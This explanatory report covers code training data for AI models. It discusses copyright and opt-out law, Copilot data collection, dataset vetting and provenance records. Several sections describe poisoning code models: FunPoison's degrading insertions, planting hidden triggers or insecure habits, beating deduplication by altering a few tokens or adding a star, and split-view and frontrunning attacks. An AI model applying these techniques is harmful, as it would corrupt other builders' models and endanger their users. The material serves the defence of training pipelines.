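In 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two coding tools whose models were trained on public repositories. The programmers gave examples in which Copilot reproduced their code almost word for word without their names or licence terms. Their main claim relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a copyright notice.

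On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that claim. It held that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk of injury, but that they had not described a violation. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) reasoned for the court that Copilot creates a new work that never had the notice, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) wrote for the group that the programmers had tried to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

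The decision is narrow. The programmers also had an "input" theory, about what the companies did with the code they took in for training, but the court declined to consider it. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not given enough notice that they meant to pursue it. Two contract claims were not part of the appeal and can continue in the lower court. One is that all the defendants broke the terms of open-source licences, and the other is that GitHub sold licensed material. None of the claims is for ordinary copyright infringement, so the judges did not have to decide whether copying code to train a model is infringement.

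Whether builders may train on someone else's code without permission usually depends on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some unauthorized copying. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them, though one let a claim over pirated copies go ahead. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since ruled that it was not fair use for Ross Intelligence to train a legal research tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in the Westlaw database. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately. Ross has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the judges "asked the wrong question" at every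 turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

An American builder therefore faces less risk from the DMCA after September, at least in the western states. The contract claims deserve more attention because they concern training on licensed code without carrying the licence terms along, which most builders do.

### The European reservation

European Union law deals with the question more directly. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), including for commercial purposes, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. This is in effect an opt-out system, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

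The directive's separate exception in Article 3 lets research organisations mine works for science even if the owner objects, but it does not cover rights in computer programs. Article 4 does cover them, but it lets owners reserve their rights. A European university may therefore have to respect an owner's reservation when it mines software, though it could ignore one when it mines novels.

The directive prescribes no format for a reservation in a repository. The owner of a website can put instructions to crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but a GitHub user does not control GitHub's. The student could add a sentence to the README or the licence file, but a crawler might not read it there. It is also uncertain whether plain language is enough. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court held that a photo agency's reservation, written in ordinary English, had not been machine-readable by the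 standards of 2021, when the copying took place. Software reads English much better now, so a court might decide differently about a recent crawl. If somebody copies the student's file into another project, the reservation, like a licence, may be left behind.

The exception may also not cover everything a model retains. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the exception did not cover those stored copies. The same reasoning could apply to a model that can reproduce a programmer's file, though the case did not involve code.

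### What GitHub takes from Copilot users

GitHub has trained on personal Copilot sessions since April 2026 unless users opt out. Besides prompts, it may collect suggestions that users accept or change, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the structure of the repository and how users navigate it. GitHub may share this data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside model providers for their own training.

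Private repositories have only partial protection. GitHub does not train on their contents "at rest", meaning in storage. But when a developer uses Copilot in a private repository, the snippets it processes count as interaction data, and GitHub may train on them unless the developer has opted out. Opting out stops only future collection.

Students and teachers who get the Pro plan for free are exempt, according to Heise's *Only with opt-out*. The newer Max plan is not exempt, according to *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* from Brethof AI, a small review site.

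The same update changed the licence that users give GitHub for everything they store on the site. The licence now explicitly includes using that content to provide and improve AI models, and it extends to GitHub's affiliates. GitHub describes the opt-out as applying to interactions with Copilot. A developer who publishes code under the GPL therefore also licenses it to GitHub under separate terms, which, unlike the GPL, mention training.

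### Owners who spoil their own code

Some researchers have looked for a defence that does not depend on builders choosing to respect code owners' wishes. If owners poison their own code, which they have the best right to change, so that it harms any model trained on it, taking it without permission is no longer worthwhile.

CoProtector, the first such system, appeared in 2022, soon after Copilot. It broke the syntax of some files, inserted code from other programs, renamed variables and reversed the meaning of comments. It could also plant a harmless backdoor that an owner could later use to show that a model had been trained on the protected code. But most of the changes left the code unable to compile, which few owners would accept just to keep it out of a training set, and the changes had little effect on a model unless the owner altered the whole dataset.

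*Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FunPoison, a tool meant to spoil code for model training while keeping the software working. FunPoison collects short statements from real Java code and repairs them until each compiles by itself. It discards any that could affect the rest of a program, for example by writing to a file, and inserts the others into working functions at points where they change nothing. Each insertion uses its own variables in a trivial way, such as checking the size of a list, because cleaning tools tend to delete unused variables.

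People who run the altered code should notice no difference. Xiao and colleagues altered 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, and the library still passed all 57,764 of its tests. But the changes affect a model trained on the code, because it learns to predict every line in a function, including the pointless ones.

The team fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on 100,000 Java functions and gave it 164 programming tasks.

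| Training data | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31% |
| Clean functions | 38% |
| FunPoison in 10% of functions | 20% |
| The same fragments in 10% of functions, placed where they never run | 38% |

Training on data with a tenth of the functions altered left the builder with a worse model than it started with. The last row suggests that the position of the fragments matters more than their content. Two CodeLlama models with 7 billion parameters also scored lower after training on the altered data than on clean data, at 23% instead of 31% and 30% instead of 38%. Filtering helped little. The better of two specialised filters caught 54% of the altered functions, and models trained on the remaining data still scored below the original.

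These results apply to fine-tuning on Java, and Xiao and colleagues leave open what would happen in large-scale pretraining. The 10% also limits what one owner can achieve, because the share of the data probably matters, as it does with accidental flaws, and no single owner supplies a tenth of a large public crawl. But one company could easily supply that much of a small fine-tuning set, particularly in a specialised field where few others publish code.

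An angry code owner could do more harm to a builder than FunPoison does. FunPoison only makes a model less useful, and a builder who tests the model will see the drop. An owner could instead fill the same files with one insecure coding habit or a hidden trigger. In the experiments described earlier, a few hundred examples were often enough to create a backdoor that ordinary tests did not reveal. The owner would not need to sneak these examples into the dataset, because the builder would collect them along with the rest of the code.

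Xiao and colleagues advise against using their method by default in collaborative open-source projects, because it could also harm builders who are entitled to use the code. They recommend that owners disclose its use in the README, dataset description or licence, and give a clean copy to anyone with permission to train. Builders who check for consent would see the warning and could ask for that copy, while those who crawl the code and ignore such notices would get the altered files without knowing it.

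## How is code vetted before it enters a training set?

Curators may have permission to use a file that is unsafe for a model to learn from. They can check safety in about nine ways, from choosing which repositories to collect to having people read a sample of files. Published code datasets use many of these checks, but mainly to select useful training code. Neither The Stack v2 nor The Stack v3 lists static analysis for security flaws among its steps, and v3 does not list a malware scan either.

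The crawl for The Stack v3 included 43.9 billion files. Hugging Face kept no content for 28.3 billion of them because they were binary, larger than 5 megabytes, or not in a programming language its software could identify. The table shows how much code remained after each later stage, with The Stack v2 for comparison.

| Stage | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
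| After removing near-duplicates | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| After quality filters and redaction | 2.0 TB | 15.9 TB |

Deduplication halved v2 but removed only about an eighth of v3. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* attributes part of the difference to a bug that made the older pipeline discard more files than BigCode intended. The largest cut in v3 came at the last stage, partly because Hugging Face set fixed limits on the amount of XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript. Most of the discarded code was repetitive or of little use for training, so the size of the cut is a poor measure of the dataset's safety.

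### Choosing sources

The strictest check is not to collect a repository at all, but Hugging Face hardly used it. Its list combined every repository in GH Archive with every GitHub address that Software Heritage had recorded, and left out only forks with fewer than five stars.

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using authoritative sources wherever possible and advises organisations not to use web-crawled data until they can examine it properly. A team fine-tuning a model can follow this advice by choosing a few hundred projects whose maintainers it knows, but a builder who needs trillions of tokens cannot. Even a well-run project can accept a bad change or lose control of an account.

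Some curators have used GitHub stars as a shortcut for vetting code. In *SantaCoder*, one of the few direct tests, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript. One model learned only from repositories with at least five stars, which removed more than 60% of the data. It scored 3 to 6 points lower than the unfiltered model on two programming tests. When filling in a missing line, it matched the original 54% of the time in Java and 37% in Python, compared with 64% and 42% for the unfiltered model. The smaller dataset may explain some of this, but the gap opened early in training, so the team concluded that the starred code was also less useful.

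The experiment did not measure security, so popular code could still contain fewer flaws. But stars are a weak defence against a deliberate attacker, who can open many accounts and give stars from each one.

### Quarantine

Downloaded code should first go to an isolated system with no access to the builder's network, passwords or finished training data. Reading a file as text does not run it, but a builder may later install a project's packages or run its tests, which can execute a stranger's commands. The NSA guidance recommends isolating sensitive operations on trusted infrastructure and not storing suspicious data. Isolation protects the builder's systems but not a model later trained on the file.

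### When content changes after a curator lists it

A hash check at download confirms that a file is the one the curator examined. Without it, a dataset is open to split-view poisoning, in which the curator and a later user receive different content from the same address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the danger with image datasets. The curators publish a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what its addresses return.

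An attacker could have spent no more than $60 a year to control at least 0.01% of any of the datasets, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it, or roughly 750,000 images, for less than $1,000. The team trained a model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, and the attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought a few of the expired domains and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice.

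To guard against altered files, the curator can publish a hash of each file, and the downloading software can discard any file that does not match. Six of the image datasets now include these hashes. The check can also discard many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. This is less of a problem for code, because a file in a fixed version of a project does not change.

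An abandoned account is the closest equivalent to an expired domain for repositories. If an owner deletes or renames an account, someone else may be able to register the old name and publish different code at the same address. An attacker could also steal a dormant account or offer to take over a neglected project. A dataset that lists only repository names is exposed to all of these risks.

The Stack lets users detect code that has changed since it was collected. BigCode released v2 as a list of identifiers computed from the files' contents, so altered code no longer matches its identifier. Hugging Face includes the code itself in v3, with a hash for each file. If a user wants something that v3 leaves out, such as a PDF, and downloads the project from GitHub by name, they get the current version, which may have changed. They can avoid this by requesting the commit ID recorded in the dataset,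 which identifies the exact version of the project. If that version is no longer available, the request fails.

A hash check cannot help if the file was already harmful when the curator collected it.

### When content changes just before a snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning works even on sites where moderators quickly undo bad edits. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month, copying the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before then, and the snapshot would keep the bad version even if a volunteer reversed the edit an hour later.

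The team combined these predictions with records of how quickly editors reverse bad changes, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. The team made no edits, and expects that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these shares.

Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, which the team estimated would protect 89.5% of them if the process took 24 hours. It could also delay releasing each snapshot and first apply any corrections made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

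A malicious repository owner can make a harmful change at any time before the crawl, because nobody else will undo it. Timing matters more to someone who controls a project briefly, for instance with a stolen password, or whose contribution the maintainers accept but remove the next day. A regular release schedule, like the three-month cycle BigCode planned, would help such an attacker choose the date. A curator can respond by crawling at unannounced times and in random order. Collecting a version several weeks old would also help, if the curator first checks whether the maintainers have since reversed any of its changes. Hugging Face took the latest version of each project's default branch for v3.

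Curators can also check their sources again later, as the NSA guidance recommends. According to its release notes, one version of BigCode's *The Stack v2* leaves out repositories that had become private or unreachable. GitHub may have taken some of them down, but BigCode had already trained StarCoder2 on an earlier version.

### Malware scans

In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe scanning the Stack v2 dataset with ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner. They added signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, but left out those likely to cause false alarms. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

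We cannot tell from that count whether public code contains little malware or the scanner missed much of it. Signatures work well for detecting copies of known malicious programs, but they do not help with new ones, and they would miss an ordinary-looking script that an attacker wrote to teach a model weak encryption. Still, a scan is an easy precaution, and a team that builds on v3 should run its own.

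### Deduplication

Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. To find near-copies, the pipelines behind v2 and v3 split each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimate the files' Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs two files share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Files with a similarity of at least 0.7 count as duplicates. A technique called MinHash makes the estimate from short summaries of the files, so the software does not have to compare every pair in full.

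Suppose an attacker copies a short file containing 100 different five-token runs. Changing one token alters up to five runs, so the two versions may share only 95 of 105 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.90. Four changes spread through the file can reduce this to 80 of 120, a similarity of 0.67. Renaming a variable that appears four times could therefore get the copy past the filter. Deduplication removes carelessly copied poison but is a weak defence against an attacker who rewrites each copy.

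The software also misses some duplicates. In a test on 200,000 Python files, Ben Allal and colleagues found that their improved settings still missed 24% of the pairs that were more than 85% similar. Newer pipelines add a second comparison, which corrects false matches but cannot recover pairs that the first stage never proposed. Hugging Face checks the similarity of each proposed pair in v3, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing files by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other.

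Builders have good reasons to deduplicate code even when no attacker is involved. Stronger deduplication raised the SantaCoder models' scores by 1 to 3 points on one programming test. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) reports that removing near-duplicates reduced its training data by a further 20%.

When choosing between copies of a file for v3, Hugging Face keeps the one from the repository with the most stars. It breaks ties by the number of forks, then by whether the file has a permissive licence, and finally by which repository is older. This rule protects well-known code, since an altered copy of a popular file will normally lose to the original. It gives much less protection to the student's script, which has no stars. If an attacker copies the script, adds a flaw and gives the new repository a single star, Hugging Face will keep the attacker's version. Even without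 the star, a copy with an MIT licence would win, because licence is considered before age.

### Secrets and personal data

Researchers measure a detector by its precision, the share of its findings that are correct, and its recall, the share of the real items that it finds. Hugging Face cleaned v3 with StarPII, a detection model that BigCode built in 2023 after paying 1,399 people to mark personal data in 12,000 files. *StarCoder* (2023) compares it with simple pattern matching on 4,000 test files.

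| Type of data | Pattern matching: precision | Pattern matching: recall | StarPII: precision | StarPII: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| IP addresses | 71% | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Keys | 4% | 49% | 62% | 81% |

Email addresses have a recognisable form, but many keys look like any other random string. Pattern matching raised about 27 false alarms for every real key and still missed half of the keys. StarPII misses about one key in five, but that rate is approximate because the test files contained only 118 keys. The true rate may be somewhat worse, because a check of 300 files found that the people who labelled the data had marked only 91% of the keys and passwords.

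StarPII is less reliable on ordinary prose, which is also common in repositories. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) tested StarPII on text other than code and found that it failed to detect any personal data in 26% to 70% of cases, depending on the test. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, failed in 1% to 6%. A curator could therefore use one detector for code and another for READMEs and discussions.

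*CIDR* (2026), which describes a dataset of industrial code, sets out a stricter procedure. Its pipeline combines five detectors and, in code files, changes only comments and quoted text, so a false alarm cannot break a function name. If any secret remains afterward, the curators withhold the whole repository until someone has investigated. The pipeline also scans every earlier version of each project, because a password the student deletes from the script remains in the project's history. Hugging Face collected no history for v3, so deleting the password before the crawl would have been enough, but a dataset that includes commits needs the fuller search.

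Working credentials reach training data. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reported that the company Truffle Security had scanned Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many builders use. The scan covered 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages, according to ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found*. It found 11,908 live keys and passwords. Developers had often written keys directly into web forms and JavaScript, according to *Teaching bad habits*, an article in The Stack, a news site unrelated to the dataset of the same name.

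Public code repositories have problems similar to those in Common Crawl, a dataset of web pages. When Ben Allal and colleagues scanned the Python files in an early version of The Stack, their tools flagged an email address, IP address or key in 1.2 million of 15.1 million files, about 8%. Some of these were false alarms, and many of the addresses were probably harmless.

Redaction reduces the chance that a model will repeat a key, but the key still works, and anyone can copy it from the original page. Only its owner can cancel it, so a curator who finds a live key should try to tell the owner.

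### Static analysis and quality filters

Static analysis could catch the student's query, and the cleaning experiment by Improta and colleagues supports using it before training. The Stack's curators probably skipped this step because of the dataset's scale. A tool would need separate rules for each of the 713 programming languages in v3, and even a low rate of false alarms would remove a lot of sound code. A builder could start with the few languages that matter most to its users. Because v3 keeps each project's files together, a tool can follow a user's input from one file to the next.

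Quality filters are much simpler. Hugging Face removed files in which less than a quarter of the characters were letters, lines averaged more than 100 characters, or a comment near the top indicated that a program had generated the file. It also removed files with large blocks of encoded data. That rule may catch some malware, since attackers often hide programs in encoded text, but the filters are meant to remove clutter.

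Most poisoned files would pass these filters, because an attacker can read the published limits and stay within them. These limits change slowly. *MidTool* (2026) describes a pipeline that still uses adapted versions of the original StarCoder's rules for line length and the share of letters.

### Human sampling

People can spot problems that no rule covers. For The Stack v2, 15 volunteers inspected about 1,000 file extensions and excluded 130 of them. Lozhkov and colleagues limited the inspection to extensions with more than 1,000 files that also made up over 0.5% of their language. The volunteers were looking for poor training data, not security flaws.

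Random sampling finds common problems more easily than rare ones. If a share *p* of the files is bad, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* files is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 5% of files have a flaw, a reviewer who reads 60 of them has a 95% chance of finding one. If an attacker had hidden 250 poisoned files among the 654 million that BigCode scanned for malware, reviewers would have to read about 1.8 million files for an even chance of coming across one, and would then have to recognise it. Sampling works well for measuring common flaws and checking whether the other filters work, but finding rare poisoned files requires specialised detectors that pick out suspicious files first.

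### Code written by AI

Code models write a growing share of public code, which curators use to train new models. The Stack v3 covers roughly two more years of GitHub than v2, a period in which coding assistants became common. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* does not report what percentage of the crawl is AI-written, but the share on GitHub has probably risen since.

Model-written code weakens several of the checks. It is usually tidy, with short lines and plenty of comments, so it passes quality filters whether or not it is secure. Deduplication is less effective because a model can write the same insecure pattern in hundreds of different ways. A builder who trains on a model's output may also pass on mistakes that the model introduced.

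Some developers name the AI assistant that helped write their code, often in commit messages. Hugging Face did not collect those messages for v3, but a builder can look them up through the commit ID. The dataset also records when each repository was created and when each file last changed, though those dates are only as accurate as GitHub's data. A builder could use them to give older code more weight, or to train one model on each period and compare the models' flaws. Leaving out recent code altogether would lose the newer libraries and language features that made a fresh crawl worthwhile.

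## How is the origin of training data recorded, and what does the record prove?

When a repository turns out to be malicious, a builder can check whether any of its files are in the training set only if someone recorded where each file came from. With good records, the builder can trace a bad file to the datasets that contain it, and sometimes to the models trained on those datasets. Records cannot show that a file is safe or what a model learned from it. Software cannot link most models on Hugging Face to their training data, because the models' makers do not name the data in a machine-readable form.

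### Records for people and records for software

A datasheet is a document in which the makers of a dataset describe its contents, collection method, intended use and licence. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). Hugging Face's version is the dataset card, which appears on a dataset's download page. The card for The Stack v3 contains an explanation of each filter and a warning about malicious code, which help a team decide whether the dataset suits its purpose.

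A dataset card goes out of date if nobody edits it, and curators often copy text from one version's card to the next. BigCode built The Stack v2 from a September 2023 copy of the Software Heritage archive, but its card describes some of the project's policy work as "ongoing as of October 25th, 2022".

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that make up an AI system. The idea comes from manufacturing and was adapted for ordinary software before AI. A company that uses hundreds of models can search their bills for a dataset in seconds, but someone would have to read the cards to find it there. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP. Both are recognised standards for ordinary software, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), but support for datasets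 and models came later.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published a voluntary list of what a bill for an AI system should contain. For each dataset it asks for ten items:

- name, description, content and a unique identifier
- a hash
- provenance, including how the makers collected and processed the data
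- statistical properties
- sensitivity, such as whether the data includes personal information
- the software used to make the dataset, and any dataset it derives from
- licence

These items describe a dataset as a whole. A reader could learn from a bill that a model was trained on The Stack v3, but would need the dataset's own file records to find the student's script.

The formats also differ in how well they describe data. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for a stricter format, objects that CycloneDX cannot show how two datasets are related or what role each played in training. It makes a similar complaint about SPDX, although SPDX has had a *Dataset* profile that covers data preparation since version 3. That profile requires every dataset to have exactly one declared licence, which is the one its makers state, and one concluded licence, which is the one the bill's author believes applies.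 For The Stack v3, the declared licence would be the open data licence on the collection, so a reader could easily miss that each file inside keeps its own licence or has none.

### Logs and permanent identifiers

Datasets change as curators remove files, redact passwords and correct licences. An append-only log lists every change in order. Each entry normally includes a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who altered an old entry would also have to change all the later ones, and people with an earlier copy would notice. The NSA guidance recommends keeping a signed log of this kind and having whoever revises the data sign the new version. If a curator redacts the student's password, the curator adds a signed entry to the log, and the entry for the original file stays.

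Opt-outs and privacy requests are hard to honor if the files are stored in a log that nobody can erase. One solution is to keep the files outside the log, so the curator can delete the student's script on request and leave only its hash and the reason for removal in the log.

A log of training data is more useful if it refers to files by names that never change, such as Software Heritage's identifiers. Unlike repository names, these are based on a file's content, so they stay the same wherever the file appears. The archive also assigns identifiers to folders, commits and whole repositories, links them in one graph, and records when and where its crawler saw each item. The identifier format became an international standard in 2025.

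The Stack v2 uses these identifiers and also gives the date the archive visited each repository. Hugging Face crawled GitHub directly for v3, so the newer dataset no longer links to an archive that keeps a copy if the owner deletes the project.

### The record of one file

The table shows what a full record of the student's script might contain. The entries are invented, and the last column compares them with what Hugging Face supplies for files in The Stack v3.

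| Item | Entry | Supplied in The Stack v3? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Repository "student/shop-tools", file "customers.py" | Yes |
| Commit | 4e1f09… | Yes |
| Licence | None detected | Yes |
| Licence detector | ScanCode, with its version number | Name only, in the dataset card |
| Retrieval date | 2 August 2025 | No, only the date the whole crawl ended |
| Filter results | Passed the quality filters; one password replaced; no security scan | In part |
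| Hash | 90b7c2… | Yes |
| Signer | The curator | No |

The detector's version matters because a later release might find a licence that the earlier one missed. If nobody ran a security scan, that is also worth recording, since a reader might otherwise assume somebody did.

Hugging Face assigns the hash when its software first decodes a file, and replaces passwords later. Unless it then recalculates the hash, a user who hashes the redacted script will get a different value and may suspect tampering. A full record would include a hash of the file as the curator found it and a hash of the text used to train the model.

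### A year later

Suppose investigators find in August 2026 that a thief took over the student's account in July 2025 and added a line to the script to send every customer's details to another server. A builder who used The Stack v3 can look up the repository and see which commit Hugging Face collected. The collected copy would be clean if the thief had made the change after that commit, but in this example the commit already includes the added line.

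The builder must then look for copies, because deduplication may have kept the script in the training version under another repository's name. A search for the student's repository might find nothing even though the malicious code was in the data. The builder can find the copies in the full version of the dataset, where Hugging Face lists every repository that contains each distinct file and gives near-copies a shared group number.

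Other datasets are harder to search. A team may have taken a few thousand files from The Stack for fine-tuning and dropped the columns it did not need, including the original hashes. Someone searching that dataset would then have to compare the text itself.

Investigators tracing a bad file from datasets to models depend on what each builder recorded. BigCode's release notes list v2.0.1 as the dataset version behind StarCoder2, so anyone can check whether a suspect repository was available for its training. The version number is not quite enough, because BigCode made one training selection with 17 languages and another with more than 600. A builder should record which selection each model used and how many times training passed over it. The bill of materials for a fine-tuned model should also identify the model it was built from, since the bad file may have been in that model's training data.

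At this point the investigators may have a list of affected datasets and models, but they don't yet know what any model learned. The record also gives them the number of bad files, which mattered a great deal in the poisoning experiments. They have to test a model to find out whether its behaviour changed.

The record also doesn't help much with removal. A curator can delete the script from the next release, but *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's parameters contain no links back to the training data, and that no general method exists for erasing data from a trained model. Retraining without the script is certain to work, but while this is affordable for a small fine-tuned model, it is very expensive for a large pretrained one.

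### Unchanged, authentic and safe

The script could have passed every check in August 2025. The hash matched, the commit came from the student's account, and in our example the curator had signed the record. These results concern three separate claims, though people often treat them as one general assurance.

A matching hash is strong evidence that a file is unchanged, but only since the moment someone calculated the hash. The thief altered the script before then. The published hash must also come from a source the attacker does not control, since someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it. The type of hash also matters. The Stack v3 uses SHA-1, and researchers have known since 2017 how to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker could offer the harmless file for inspection and later swap in the other. This attack does not work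 on a file that somebody else wrote, and newer hashes such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind.

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the file. It identifies a person only if that person alone holds the key. The curator's signature in our example is evidence that the curator collected the script, not that the student wrote it. The author's name in the commit is even weaker evidence, because Git, which stores the project's history, lets anyone enter any name. If the student had signed all their own commits with a key the thief didn't have, the missing signature on the malicious commit might have raised suspicion.

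Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a file is safe. Attackers have distributed malicious software packages with valid signatures. Similarly, according to the NSA guidance, content credentials, which are signed records attached to images and other media, help establish where something came from but do not allow a reader to decide whether it is "true".

Evidence that code is safe has to come from examining the code. A curator can record that evidence as a narrow statement, such as that a particular version of Semgrep found no problems on a particular day. A later reader can repeat the scan with better rules, which would be impossible if the record only called the file "safe".

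### How complete are real records?

The Data Provenance Initiative is a research project that audits AI datasets. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported for the project that many datasets had no explicit licence information, and that hosting sites sometimes listed a dataset under more permissive terms than its creators had intended. More recent audits have covered far more models and found that the gaps remain.

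In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the Hugging Face models that had at least one "like" in August 2025 and the models these were built from, 152,246 in all. They could link only 39,942 (26%) to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets listed only for a parent model. They found 12,514 different datasets named for the models, but could not match almost a fifth of those names to anything on Hugging Face.

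The licence records were worse. Of 1,015 datasets labelled with a common permissive licence, 96.5% lacked the licence's full text. Only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study, so the practice of including these files seems not to have carried over from software to datasets. Only 27.59% of the models trained on datasets with complete notices preserved them. A bill of materials that lists the licence as "MIT" may therefore repeat a label from a dataset that contains no licence text.

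In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how completely software could fill in an AI bill of materials from public information. They ran an OWASP tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads.

| Information in the generated bill | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
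| A description that was more than a placeholder | 0.2% |

The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. These scores are inflated because every bill earned 20 points for basic fields, such as a serial number and a format version, which the tool can fill in without any information about the model. But some builders describe their data in research papers that the tool may not have processed, so a blank field does not prove that nobody documented the data.

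The 26% and 39% figures come from different samples, but both probably overstate how well models are documented. A model counts as documented if its maker lists even one dataset. For a fine-tuned model, that may be the small dataset used for fine-tuning, with the much larger pretraining data left out. Both studies covered models of all kinds, so the figures for code models may be higher or lower.

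Builders could avoid many of these gaps by having software write the record during training. Erfan and colleagues describe several research systems that do this. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials with hashes of the datasets and details of the computing environment, and Atlas combines protected hardware with a public log. These systems make it harder for a builder to forget a dataset or change the record later, but they cannot reconstruct what went into a model that was trained without them.

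### Can a model's output lead back to its training data?

If a model writes a dangerous query, a builder would like to know which training files led to it. If the model copied a long passage word for word, a text search of the training set may find the original, and the file's record then gives the author and licence. But most output is not copied, and the dangerous query resembles thousands of files, so a text search cannot identify which of them led to it.

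*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods for harder cases into two groups. Methods in the first group estimate afterwards which examples influenced an output, for instance by calculating how a small change to the training data would have altered it. They work on existing models but give only probabilities. Methods in the second group add markers to the data or the model before training. They give more definite answers, but a builder has to plan to use them in advance.

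DebugLM belongs to the second group. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each training dataset a tag and trained the model to add the right tag to its answer whenever a debugging marker appeared in the prompt. Without the marker, the model answers normally. In effect, the builder plants a useful backdoor that the marker triggers.

The team tested the method on two 8-billion-parameter models, using five datasets that included medical advice, facts about invented authors and questions about hazardous subjects. The team used four of the datasets for instruction tuning and the fifth for reinforcement learning. The models then answered new questions from the same five sources, and a tag counted as correct if it named the dataset the question came from. For comparison, the team used outside methods to match the answers of untagged models to the datasets.

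| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Overlapping word sequences | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Keyword search | 58.0% | 57.2% |

DebugLM was accurate, but the separate classifier did slightly better, and simply comparing word sequences did almost as well, so the five datasets were evidently easy to tell apart. The methods differed more on a harder test, where the models could answer only with the letter of a multiple-choice option. This left the outside methods almost nothing to compare, and their scores fell to nearly zero on one dataset. DebugLM remained accurate, perhaps partly because it could still use the question.

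DebugLM also outperformed the other methods when the team divided the data more finely, replacing the single tag for the invented authors with 199, one for each author. But The Stack v3's training version covers 173 million repositories, many with similar code, and Mo and colleagues leave open whether tagging can work with millions of overlapping sources. None of their five main datasets consists of code.

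Even a correct tag shows only that the model associates a question with a dataset, not that the dataset caused the answer. For the student's script, the tag might read "The Stack v3", which the builder already knew.

Tags would be more informative for fine-tuning, where a builder may combine a few datasets from different suppliers. If a coding agent began leaking data, the builder could use the tags to choose which supplier's recordings to examine first. Mo and colleagues also trained their models to refuse questions associated with a chosen dataset, and the models refused almost all of those questions and hardly any others. A builder could use this as a stopgap while investigating, but in a code model, blocking a large Python dataset might block most requests for Python.

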